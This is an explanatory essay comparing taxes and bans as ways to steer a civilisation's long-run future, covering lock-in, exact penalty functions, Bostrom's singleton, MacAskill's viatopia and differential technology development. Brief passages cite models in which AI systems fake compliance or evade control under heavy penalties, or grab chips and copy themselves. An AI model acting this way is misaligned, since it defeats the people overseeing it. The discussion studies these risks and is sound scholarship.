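# Steering a Civilisation's Long-Run Course by Incentives or by Prohibition

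## What it means to steer a civilisation by bias or by ban

Steering a civilisation's long-run course means acting now to change the conditions its members will live in centuries or millennia from now, or whether it will have any members. The subject belongs partly to macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect the very long run, and partly to older work on taxes, laws and rulers in economics and political theory. Most people who write about it agree that some futures are so bad, and so hard to leave, that a civilisation should try to avoid them, but they disagree about how. An overseer could ban the actions that lead to those futures, or it could leave every action open and change the incentives and institutions around it so that the bad futures become less likely.

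Suppose a world authority worries about experiments that make viruses more contagious. Researchers run them because the results help with vaccines, but an escaped virus could, at worst, cause human extinction. The authority can outlaw all experiments above a certain number a year, or it can charge laboratories for each experiment above that number and let them decide how many to run. Outlawing the extra experiments doesn't make them impossible, so if the law is safer than the charge, as it seems to be, there must be another reason.

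A hard constraint is a rule that removes an option whatever its benefits; in politics, that means a prohibition backed by enforcement. A soft constraint is a disincentive, a reward or a change of conditions that makes an option less likely but leaves it open.

### Valleys, tilts and walls

The authority ultimately cares about the trajectory, the course a civilisation follows over centuries or longer, rather than any single event in it. In *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019), Seth Baum and colleagues use the term for civilisation's whole path over all the time it could continue to exist. An event such as a laboratory accident changes the trajectory only if the centuries after it go differently than they otherwise would have.

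*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research institute Forethought, compares a civilisation's course to the path of a ball rolling over uneven country. The ball goes up and down hills, changing speed and direction, and eventually settles in a valley. The valleys represent attractor states, which are conditions that many different courses lead into and that are hard to leave once entered.

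*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives a more exact version. It treats history as a path through the space of every state the world could be in at one moment. A region of that space is a "persistent state" if the world, after entering it, can be expected to stay there for an extremely long time. If the world is in neither of two such regions but may soon enter one, and the regions differ a lot in value, someone may be able to change the odds of which it enters. The effect of doing so will not fade with time, unlike the effects of most attempts to influence the far future. That person needs to predict only which region the world is likely to end up in, not what the year 5000 will be like.

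A civilisation may never settle into a stable state. Life has kept changing for billions of years without reaching a final arrangement, and human societies might do the same. But at least one stable state certainly exists, and people who think about the long run mostly fear three.

Extinction is the clearest case, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again, though MacAskill's Forethought essay puts better than even odds on some other species eventually rebuilding civilisation if most other mammals survived. A second case is a tyranny that never falls. The totalitarian states of the twentieth century were short-lived, and the economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), asked whether that was in their nature or a lucky accident that later tyrants could learn from. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a third case, a world shaped only by competition, in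 which beings that give up play, love or even consciousness gradually crowd out those that keep them, because they work more efficiently.

A soft constraint tilts this landscape so that most balls roll away from the feared valley, though a fast one may still roll in. A slight tilt may decide which way a ball on a ridge rolls, but it has almost no effect on a ball halfway down a steep slope. A hard constraint puts a wall in the ball's way. A high enough wall stops even a fast ball, but someone has to know where to build it, and it also blocks the way to any good ground on the far side.

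### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that a later outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. The standard example is the order of letters on an English keyboard. It suited the makers of early typewriters, people learned it, and now almost no one thinks switching is worth the trouble.

People who worry about attractor states usually use the term "lock-in" for things that might last a million years. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) applies it to a civilisation whose key aspects are "almost impossible to change". In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether advanced AI could keep institutions stable for millions of years, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman object that this depends on who would be making the change. If someone builds a ruler that has no wish to change a law, it is unclear whether the law counts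 as impossible to change.

They define lock-in by uncertainty instead. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards, so that far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are roughly those that an observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course. Extinction counts as lock-in. So would independent groups setting off to colonise space in different directions and making global coordination permanently infeasible. Nobody would be trapped in that case, but there would no longer be any chance of a civilisation that makes decisions as a whole.

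MacAskill calls this the best definition of "lock-in" he knows, but still finds the word awkward. It suggests that change is impossible, while some of the cases he most wants to capture involve rulers who could change course at any time but never do. It also suggests a sharp boundary, which the definition lacks because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable". He therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", which he reserves for effects that could easily not have happened, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifespan, and should change how valuable one expects the far future to be. Which country comes to dominate the world might be an example, even if that country's government later changes beyond recognition.

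The uncertainty definition of lock-in applies whether the outcomes are good or bad. A ban that held forever would itself be a lock-in event, because it would rule out a set of outcomes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept this. Their examples of aims that a very stable institution could preserve include a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, and they think some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking over permanently. An overseer that imposes a permanent ban is therefore deliberately doing the kind of thing it fears happening by accident, so it needs to be right about what it bans.

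### When a penalty gives the same result as a ban

Optimisation theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with finding the best choice under limits, has an exact version of the choice between the law and the charge. Let $x$ be the amount of some activity and $f(x)$ its net cost, with benefits counted as negative costs. Let $g(x)$ measure how far $x$ exceeds a safe limit, so that $g(x) \le 0$ means the limit holds. The hard version of the problem is

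$$\text{minimise } f(x) \quad \text{subject to } g(x) \le 0.$$

The soft version drops the condition and charges for any excess at a rate $c$:

$$\text{minimise } f(x) + c \cdot \max\{0,\, g(x)\}.$$

In the virus example, let $x$ be the number of experiments a country runs each year, in hundreds, and suppose their benefit to the country is $10x - x^2$ in some unit, so that $f(x) = x^2 - 10x$. Left alone, the country runs five hundred. Its secure laboratories can handle only two hundred, so $g(x) = x - 2$. Under a perfectly enforced ban, the country picks $x = 2$. Under the charge, it picks $x = 5 - c/2$ until $c$ reaches 6, and $x = 2$ for any higher $c$.

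| Charge per hundred excess experiments | Experiments run (hundreds) | Excess (hundreds) | Total charge paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

At a rate of 2, the country cuts back a little, exceeds the limit by two hundred experiments and pays for the excess. At 6 or higher, it stops exactly at the limit and pays nothing, which is the same result as the ban.

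The country would gain 6 per hundred from the first experiments past the limit. Mathematicians call this rate the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. Jorge Nocedal and Stephen Wright give the general result in their textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*. Under standard conditions, if the penalty is proportional to the excess and its rate is above the largest multiplier, the penalised problem has a local minimum at the solution of the constrained problem.

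Jiao, Pham and Nguyen (2025), in *Exact penalty functions in optimization with unbounded constraint sets*, call a penalty exact if at some rate the two problems have the same best value and the same solutions. They prove that the best values agree if and only if, at every possible $x$, the penalty at least cancels the violator's gain over the best result available within the limit. If a rate meets this condition, any higher rate also gives the same solutions. In the virus example, a rate of 3 cancels the whole gain from running five hundred experiments, but the condition fails because a country would still profit from running three hundred and fifty.

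Some penalties never hold the country exactly to the limit, however high the rate. Suppose the authority charges $c$ times the square of the excess, so that the charge for a small breach is very low. The country then exceeds the limit by $3/(1+c)$, which is always above zero; even at $c = 99$ it runs three experiments too many. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* notes that squared penalties are generally not exact, whatever the rate. The same chapter gives an example in which the gain from breaking the constraint grows with the square of the distance. Below a certain rate, the penalised problem has no solution, because a larger breach always brings a larger net gain. So if a dangerous practice has returns that grow with scale, a charge that is somewhat too low may fail to restrain it at all.

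### Why real bans leak

The ban in the example was perfect, but legislators can't write perfect bans. They can limit a country to two hundred experiments a year, set a punishment for exceeding the limit, and have inspectors look for offenders. If the fine is 12 per hundred excess experiments and the inspectors find half of the excess, a country that only counts expected costs faces an expected fine of 6 per hundred, which is just enough to keep it within the limit. If the inspectors find a quarter, the expected fine is 3, and the country runs three hundred and fifty experiments a year, as it would under an open charge of 3.

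A ban may well hold better than its expected fine would suggest. Plenty of people obey a law because it is the law, and closing a laboratory stops it from offending again, while charging it does not. But actual prohibitions only approximate the wall in the landscape picture, and getting close takes great power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that could reliably stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, and they give it uncontested military and economic dominance and as much surveillance as the task requires. Immanuel Kant doubted that law could reach so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts his view that laws lose their force as a government's range increases.

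A ban can also give way when its enforcement is working well. Forethought's study cites Japan, which almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its long isolation. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the same government that had kept guns out re-equipped with them, presumably because it feared a fight with well-armed outsiders. In the terms of the example, the multiplier had jumped, making guns worth far more than before.

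If a law and a charge are both penalties, they differ partly in size. Legislators who ban something usually want the penalty to be large enough to stop it. A tax normally leaves some of the activity in place and raises money from what remains, so a tax so high that it collects nothing is effectively a ban.

A second difference is who decides on exceptions. Under a charge, anyone who values the practice at more than the price can go ahead without permission. Suppose one country gets twice as much out of each early experiment as the others, with benefits of $20x - x^2$. At a rate of 6, the others stop at two hundred experiments and this country runs seven hundred. It pays the same rate whether it badly needs a vaccine during an epidemic or its leaders are reckless. Under a ban, either the authority decides whether to grant a licence in each case or the law allows no exceptions. Where a single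 accident could be fatal to everyone, the behaviour of the most unusual participant matters more than the average, and this is probably the best reason to think that the law in the opening example is safer.

Whether a ban or a charge requires more knowledge depends on the case. To write the ban, the authority needs to know only the limit, 2. To set an equally strict charge, it also needs to know the 6, which is how much the experiments are worth to the people who run them. Those people know this value better than the authority does and have reasons to understate it, and it may change as technology changes. But a ban works only if someone can name the forbidden thing in advance. Bostrom doubts that this is possible for the competitive future he fears, since dangerous new kinds of being could emerge from growth, learning and combination in ways nobody predicted, and preventing them all might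 require a completely static society. His own remedy relies on taxes and subsidies. If the risk simply rises with every experiment, with no threshold, any limit in the statute is arbitrary, whereas a charge equal to the expected harm of one more experiment needs no such limit.

### Who does the steering

An oversight body is any institution charged with watching and influencing a civilisation's long-run course. Such bodies range from a panel that publishes advice to a world authority with police.

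*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the powerful end of the range, a "singleton", as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, which Bostrom says include taxation. A world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as all humankind under one common political authority, could be a singleton, but not if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a dictatorship, but also singletons that are not governments, such as an overwhelmingly powerful machine or a moral code so widely shared and well enforced that it coordinates everybody's behaviour without a central office.

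Steering a civilisation raises three separate questions: what to steer, by what means, and who should do it. An overseer might steer one technology, or it might steer values, institutions and the distribution of power, which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists as the things that could be locked in during the coming century. It might use bans or charges for either. The choice of means doesn't settle who should hold the power. An advisory panel can recommend a prohibition, states with no common ruler can agree to one by treaty, and a singleton could in principle govern by taxes alone. Fear of a world government therefore isn't by itself a reason to prefer taxes to bans. Charging every laboratory on Earth for its excess experiments would itself require someone able to count the experiments and collect from countries unwilling to pay.

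## The case for a world authority that taxes and subsidises

The fullest early argument for steering a civilisation by taxes is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution*. He leaves sudden disasters aside and thinks that ordinary competition, if never restrained, could slowly remove everything people value. A world authority might have to tax some ways of life and subsidise others to stop it, he thinks.

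Bostrom questions the comfortable view that evolution tends to improve things. Evolution has produced minds, language and science, and the last few centuries have made people much richer and longer-lived, but this record could be luck. If life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it arose before anyone there could think, the thinkers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken run of success. A trend that was reliable in the past can also end. Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect this one either to continue or to end.

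### How competition could empty the world

One of Bostrom's two scenarios, the "mindless outsourcers", begins with uploading, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running it as a computer program. Some uploaded people make many copies of themselves. Engineers learn to split minds into modules and connect modules from different minds, and a market in modules develops. An upload no longer needs to know arithmetic, because it can rent a module to do its accounts. It rents language skills too, and finally hands over its private decisions to a module that reads its goals and manages its assets. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, and the outsourcers gradually displace them. Eventually there may be no human-like minds left, only single modules and huge colonies of modules. Possibly none of these would be conscious, in which case nobody would benefit from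 that world's wealth and advanced technology. Bostrom doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans, as long as the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

In his other scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers may well be conscious, but they spend their lives on repetitive drudgery because that way of life spreads fastest. People enjoy jokes, dancing and friendship today partly because a taste for such things helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but that taste may not remain an advantage.

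Modern comfort may be just as temporary. Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, which has grown slowly because humans take years to mature and many don't want large families. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. If their population doubled every three days, it would grow about a thousandfold in a month, and no economy could keep up. Incomes would fall until uploads could barely afford to copy themselves, leaving little to spend on leisure.

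Perhaps play would survive as a way of showing off, as a peacock's tail does. A display that uses up resources proves that its owner has some to spare. Bostrom finds this hope weak because many such displays serve to attract mates, which uploads don't need. An auditor could also certify someone's abilities using fewer resources than a display would. And some displays have little value of their own. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

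Beren Millidge took a less bleak view of competition in a December 2025 talk, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, suggesting that it might favour affection, play and curiosity even among advanced AI systems. A reader objected that such a system could win more simply by acquiring chips, running more copies of itself and using them to acquire more chips. In a July 2025 talk on whether good values can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised the possibility that any intelligent mind able to model itself is conscious. If so, the outsourcers' world would be less empty than it looks, though perhaps still joyless. Carlsmith still thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly turn out badly enough that nobody should simply let it run.

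### Dying out and losing ground

Bostrom calls beings "eudaemonic agents" if they keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake, even when this makes them less competitive. More efficient rivals could outcompete them in two senses. The rivals could take over their resources until the eudaemonic agents died out, as usually happens when one species displaces another. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the population and its wealth kept shrinking.

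Suppose the two groups start equal, and the eudaemonic agents grow by 3% a year while their rivals grow by 5%. After a century there are nineteen times as many eudaemonic agents as before, but they make up only 13% of the total. After two centuries they make up about 2%. Bostrom counts this as a disaster too, because the rivals use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

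A shrinking share is therefore bad only when it harms the eudaemonic agents. Some rivals could be harmless or even useful. Robots that owned property but felt nothing might create so much new wealth that everyone else ended up with more. Bostrom's stated aim is to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to keep that total from falling to zero.

### Why he rejects prevention alone

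He sees only two possible remedies: keep the harmful types from arising, or change conditions so that eudaemonic agents can hold their own.

Some unwanted changes look preventable. A computer can check a copied mind against the original before running it, and doctors could screen embryos for unwanted mutations. But these checks catch only copying errors, not the unpredictable changes of character that may come from a borrowed module or a new idea as easily as from growing up. A static society might prevent those too, but it would have to ban personal experimentation and any change in how it organised itself, and Bostrom considers such a world undesirable in itself.

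Even perfect control over new minds would come too late, since the present population surely includes people who would copy themselves many times and give up their leisure to get ahead. Prevention would require these people to disappear somehow, and he can think of no practical and ethical way to do that, so he calls it a "non-starter" as the main strategy. He would still use it in a supporting role where it is cheap and ethically acceptable and the harm is clear and specific, as with a law against building powerful artificial intelligences with goals hostile to human values.

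This implies a good argument for taxes, though he doesn't spell it out. Prevention has to succeed every time, because a single fast-spreading type that slips through can multiply until it dominates. With a tax, the authority can let the type appear and then slow its growth, so it only has to recognise new types once they emerge, not forecast them. The size of this advantage depends on how fast the authority can respond. If a population doubles every three days, an authority that needs a year to adjust its tax code is probably no better off than one that tried to predict what would emerge.

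### Taxing the outsourcers

A type's fitness is its success at spreading in its surroundings, which include laws and other people's attitudes. A fitness function is the rule that links a type's traits to that success. A farmer who fights badly does better in a country with police than in one without. Bostrom therefore rejects the complaint that his remedy would prop up the weak, since who counts as strong depends partly on how a society is organised. He proposes deliberately adjusting the fitness function so that the eudaemonic way of life spreads best in at least one niche.

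To do this, he prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds to the cruder method of banning outsourcing. Suppose an upload could save 10 units of income by outsourcing its arithmetic, 4 by outsourcing its language and 2 by outsourcing its private decisions. Under a ban, it would lose all 16. Under a tax of 5 per task, it would outsource only the arithmetic, pay the tax and keep the other 5. It would still handle its own language and private decisions, the economy would lose 6 units instead of 16, and the authority would have 5 to spend on subsidies. In general, outsourcing continues where it brings the greatest returns, and the authority sets the tax high enough to keep eudaemonic agents thriving. How high that would have to be is a hard question.

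The example works well partly because the most profitable task to outsource is also the one people would miss least. Under a flat tax, uploads would first outsource the tasks that save the most money, and those savings may have nothing to do with how much the tasks matter. If consciousness depended on the function that was most profitable to outsource, uploads would give that one up first. The authority would need a special rate for it, so it would have to know which functions consciousness depends on, and nobody knows that yet. A selective ban requires the same knowledge, but a ban on all outsourcing doesn't. Bostrom doesn't consider this advantage of the cruder method.

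### Why a market would not do it unaided

Bostrom considers the objection that people who value play and consciousness should be willing to pay for them without any subsidy. He points out that governments today see no special need to tax investment so that people will consume more. But he gives three reasons for doubting that free choice would be enough.

Property rights may not hold, because immensely powerful rivals could rob the eudaemonic agents in a coup, through many small thefts, or by pressing governments for laws that favour them. Even perfect enforcement would protect only what somebody already owns. Most of the universe has no owner, and the most efficient colonists would presumably reach it first.

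Values may also drift. For a eudaemonic population to last, its members must either live forever without changing their preferences or pass them on undiluted. If one in a hundred abandoned those preferences in each generation and nobody returned to them, little more than a third of the population would still hold them after a hundred generations. Bostrom suggests a private safeguard, a "safety pact", in which someone about to alter their own mind gives trusted friends the power to reverse the change if the earlier self would have disapproved of it.

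The remaining reason is free riding. A million people may all want conscious, playful beings to exist in the distant future. Each sees that their own contribution would make almost no difference and spends the money on something else, so those beings disappear even though everyone would have preferred to pay a share.

Lo and Zhao (2026) find a similar difficulty using a formal model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In the model, AI systems compete to reproduce, and some spend part of their resources on helping humans, which slows their growth. If the help makes humanity better off in ways that benefit rival systems as much as the helpers, selection works against helping. Helping can survive if humans reward the helpers in particular, for example by restoring them first after a failure that hits many systems at once. But telling helpers from other systems takes effort,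 while everyone may share the benefit, so humans who leave that effort to others do better than those who make it.

The model also suggests that a temporary programme of incentives would not be enough. Humans can make helpful behaviour common by restricting which systems may run, but once they lift the restrictions, it gradually erodes unless something else continues to reward it. This supports Bostrom's idea of changing what selection rewards. Lo and Zhao also find that very strong penalties can backfire when humans judge imperfectly, because appearing to comply or evading control becomes more advantageous than complying. A heavy tax on outsourcing would presumably lead outsourcers to disguise themselves.

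### Why he thinks only a singleton could do it

A compulsory tax solves the free-rider problem inside a country, but not between countries. If one country taxes outsourcing and its neighbours don't, the neighbours grow faster, and the taxing country must eventually drop the policy or become marginal. Selection then operates between countries. A country that foresees this may give up its eudaemonic activities before any rival overtakes it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no external competitors.

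A country that banned outsourcing on its own would also fall behind, probably faster than one that taxed it. The argument for a singleton therefore gives no reason to prefer taxes to bans. The case for taxes has to rest on their lower cost and their tolerance of surprises.

He argues that the singleton must have no external competitors and must regulate its internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution can arise from within. To prevent such challenges, he proposes separate tax codes for eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents, "perhaps" together with an outright ban on creating the most dangerous types. If the singleton spreads into space, every colonist should have a basic desire to obey its laws and pass that desire on to any descendants. The singleton could delay distant colonisation until it knew how to ensure this. If it met these conditions, it could be a minimal structure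 that barely disturbed anyone's life, and it could permit experiments because it would keep the power to intervene later.

A singleton might even arise without a plan. Bostrom imagines a general war over resources in which alliances would include both kinds of agent. If advanced beings could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might negotiate a place on the winning side and be safe from then on. The victorious alliance would in effect be a singleton. Bostrom would rather create one deliberately than reach it through a war that might kill everyone. But he treats whether a singleton is necessary and what to promote now as separate questions, because a singleton could also make a global tyranny permanent.

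The word "only" may be too strong. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi names two other conditions that could in principle stop competition from deciding everything. One is strong cooperation among independent parties. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited their licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, and they policed the system themselves. The other is a strong advantage for defenders, which would let a community live inefficiently without being conquered. Before modern ships, living on remote islands protected some hunter-gatherers from farming societies.

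Cooperation is a doubtful counterexample. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, so lasting cooperation among all the major powers would probably count as one too. Defensive advantage is a real exception because it removes the need to coordinate, but nobody knows whether future technology will provide it.

### The force behind the tax

A worldwide tax on outsourcing, like a charge on every laboratory, needs an authority that can collect from those unwilling to pay. The authority must also stop any group from leaving or arming itself to escape the tax. Present international bodies can't do this. Assadi gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds them trying to build nuclear weapons, but a determined government can do without the help. Assadi argues that global bodies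 able to enforce their decisions directly would have become a world government.

By Bostrom's definition, a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, so it cannot let anyone become independent enough to stop paying taxes. Colonists must also want to obey. Both are hard constraints, and his taxes and subsidies operate within them.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a tax meant only to make alcohol harder to get differs "only in degree" from prohibition, and is justifiable only if prohibition would be (quoted in Cato Unbound, 2008). For anyone who can't afford the higher price, he added, the tax is a prohibition. This matters a great deal in a world of uploads living near subsistence. Many of them would have nothing to spare, so a tax on their way of life would determine how many of them could exist.

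Courts do distinguish the two. As the National Constitution Center's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* recounts, the US Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that Congress could not use its power over commerce to order people to buy health insurance, but could tax those who went without it. Four dissenting judges replied that a penalty punishes an unlawful act, and that the Court had sometimes found a tax so onerous that it was really a penalty. The Court also held that Congress could not make states expand Medicaid, a health programme, by threatening to withhold their existing Medicaid funds, because this left them no genuine choice. A singleton's subsidies could become coercive in the same way if eudaemonic minds came to depend on them for survival.

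The best reply on Bostrom's behalf is that using force only to collect a tax on outsourcing leaves more options open than using it to ban the practice. Suppose two singletons have identical police, but one bans outsourcing and the other taxes it. Under the tax, the upload in the example can keep renting its arithmetic, and useful robots keep working if they can pay the tax. If the authority has misjudged which minds are harmful, the people it has wronged lose money but can carry on, and their willingness to pay is evidence of the mistake. Under the ban they have to stop, and much of that evidence never appears. This reply has real weight because such mistakes are likely when nobody yet knows which kinds of mind are conscious.

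The case for taxes and subsidies is weaker where a single mistake could be fatal, which is presumably why Bostrom keeps an outright ban in reserve. Carlsmith considers "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. The remedies he lists are a ban on creating such agents and enforced limits on reproduction, space colonisation or military power. He finds these remedies frightening, but bargaining fails because locusts want the waste that everyone else would agree to avoid. A tax would still slow them down, since they couldn't use the resources they handed over to make more locusts, but they would keep paying it only while someone stronger forced them to.

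## The case for aiming at a safe intermediate state

Bostrom's singleton would have to know which ways of life are worth keeping before it could tax some and subsidise others. MacAskill doubts that anyone knows this yet. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he argues that society should steer towards a "viatopia", a condition from which it could reach many good futures, and put off choosing among them until people understand more. Lost hikers do something similar when they climb to high ground to survey the country before deciding where to go.

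### Viatopia, utopia and piecemeal reform

Utopians decide what the ideal society is and aim for it. MacAskill objects that every generation has felt sure of its ideal and that its descendants have found the mistakes obvious. He expects that any utopia designed today would look abhorrent to wiser people later.

Other reformers reject grand plans and solve the most urgent problem, then the next. The philosopher Karl Popper called this "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it "protopianism". MacAskill compares it to a search procedure that only steps uphill, and so may never reach a higher hill on the far side of a dip. He thinks this approach works well in ordinary times but not when many huge problems arrive at once, as he expects when companies build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. For example, urgency alone can't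 settle whether society should speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, because both options address an urgent problem.

Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, defends modest utopias. He thinks averting apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of a society worth having, provided they hold them with humility. His disagreement with MacAskill may be small in practice, since people who keep revising their utopia are treating it as a direction to travel in.

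### What a viatopia would contain

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill proposes "societal primary goods", which would help a society whatever future its members want. His examples are wealth, advanced science and technology, enough cooperation to prevent wars and other contests that leave the parties worse off overall, the means to profit from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

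A rich and safe society could still settle too early on a bad idea, so he adds conditions that would help it correct itself. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible and encourage people to reflect on their values. Its public debates should favour better arguments over time, and the way it makes decisions should help people realise what they value. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the whole list provisional.

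The demand for stability conflicts with the demand for open options, because a society that protects its institutions from being overturned closes off at least the futures in which someone overturns them. In the landscape picture, a viatopia is a plateau with many valleys within reach. MacAskill wants something to stop the ball from rolling into the worst ones, but he doesn't say whether it should be a slope (incentives) or a wall (prohibitions).

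A note in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of the essay, defines "viatopia" exactly. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so a highly intelligent and well-informed observer today would see only one chance in ten thousand of anything better. An outcome is the society's whole history, so a good result reached by a dictator's coup can count as worse than the same result reached fairly.

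Suppose a best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0.

| Society's prospects | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to survive, with a future worth 30 | 30 | No |
| 60% chance of 100, 40% chance of extinction | 60 | Yes |
| 70% chance of 100, 30% chance of a future worth −100 | 40 | No |

By this definition, a society with a 40% chance of extinction can qualify, while a perfectly safe but mediocre one does not. MacAskill lists low catastrophic risk as a useful good, but the definition doesn't require it. For people who don't think value can be measured on such a scale, he offers an alternative definition, which requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. The society in the second row would not meet it. An overseer whose main aim is to avoid permanent catastrophe should probably prefer the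 alternative.

A viatopia needs less agreement than a utopia. That is the best answer to the reader of the newsletter who objected that people can't agree on anything important, so hoping for consensus about the long run is itself utopian. A monk and a merchant can both want peace and a low risk of catastrophe, though they may find it harder to agree on who should arrange the debates so that better arguments win.

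### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill earlier promoted a more specific proposal, the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and works out what a good future would be before committing to one. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, an essay on the proposal, describes Ord's three stages of history. Humanity entered the first, the Precipice, a time of constant danger, in 1945. If it survives, it can hold the long reflection, and only then try to achieve its potential. MacAskill says the long reflection can begin only once the risk of extinction has fallen to "basically zero".

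*Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects several estimates of how long such a reflection would last: Ord suggested centuries or more, Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill, in 2018, perhaps a million years. MacAskill now thinks it might take little calendar time, because superintelligence could do so much thinking quickly. He therefore treats the long reflection as only one form a viatopia might take. Another is Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own ideals, anyone may leave, and no community may impose its ideal on the rest.

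It may be hard for a society to make itself safe first and then begin the long reflection. Bringing extinction risk close to zero might require so much policing that it stifled the free thought the reflection needs, and some critics think the programme would be illiberal in practice. Its success therefore depends largely on whether a society can become safe by gentler means.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

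The main gentler method is differential technological development, speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing those that endanger them. In China's Warring States era, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi helped besieged cities defend themselves, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests this may be the earliest attempt to promote some technologies in order to limit the harm from others.

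Bostrom gave the method its name in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, nobody can fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little cheating does little harm, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom wanted defences against such machines to be in place before many groups could build them, and vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come before biological weapons.

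Sandberg connects this to Bostrom's later conjecture that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is technically possible. If that is true, a ban can only delay a dangerous technology, but the order in which technologies arrive may not be fixed. Sandberg sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to begin before anyone invented vaccines. If vaccines had come first, the epidemics that devastated the Americas after Europeans arrived need not have happened.

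In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders. Their summary of the paper divides protective technologies into three kinds. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology, defensive technologies reduce the harm without modifying it, and substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk. Sandberg's examples include locks that stop anyone without a code from arming a nuclear weapon, car seat belts, and solar panels in place of coal. The locks show how a safety technology can fail when people add it late. The American military resented them and may have set the codes to a row of zeros.

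Sandbrink and colleagues presented their proposal more modestly over time. They called it a "principle" in 2022, but by the end of 2023 they had revised the paper to describe it as one "lens" for generating options. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped the old name.

### The odds that the defence comes first

Suppose a danger and its defence arrive at random and independently, at rates of $a$ and $b$ per year. The probability that the defence comes first is

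$$\int_0^\infty b e^{-bt} \cdot e^{-at}\, dt = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

Here $b e^{-bt}$ is the probability density of the defence arriving at time $t$, and $e^{-at}$ is the probability that the danger hasn't arrived by then. If the danger comes first, people wait another $1/b$ years on average for the defence. Multiplying that wait by the probability that the danger comes first gives the average time people are exposed. With both rates at 0.1, each technology takes ten years on average.

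| Policy | $a$ | $b$ | Chance that the defence comes first | Average exposure (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 5 |
| Double the rate of the defence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 67% | 1.7 |
| Halve the rate of the danger | 0.05 | 0.1 | 67% | 3.3 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.2 | 80% | 1 |

Doubling $b$ and halving $a$ improve the odds equally, because the odds depend only on the ratio of the two rates. But doubling $b$ leaves less exposure than halving $a$, since it also shortens the wait after a lost race. Politics aside, this is a reason to favour speeding up defences over slowing down dangers.

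Even with both policies, the danger comes first one time in five. To reduce that to one time in a hundred, the defence would have to arrive at 99 times the danger's rate. A civilisation may also face many such races. If it faces ten independent ones and has an 80% chance of winning each, it wins them all only about 11% of the time. Losing a race isn't always fatal, but this approach can't guarantee safety.

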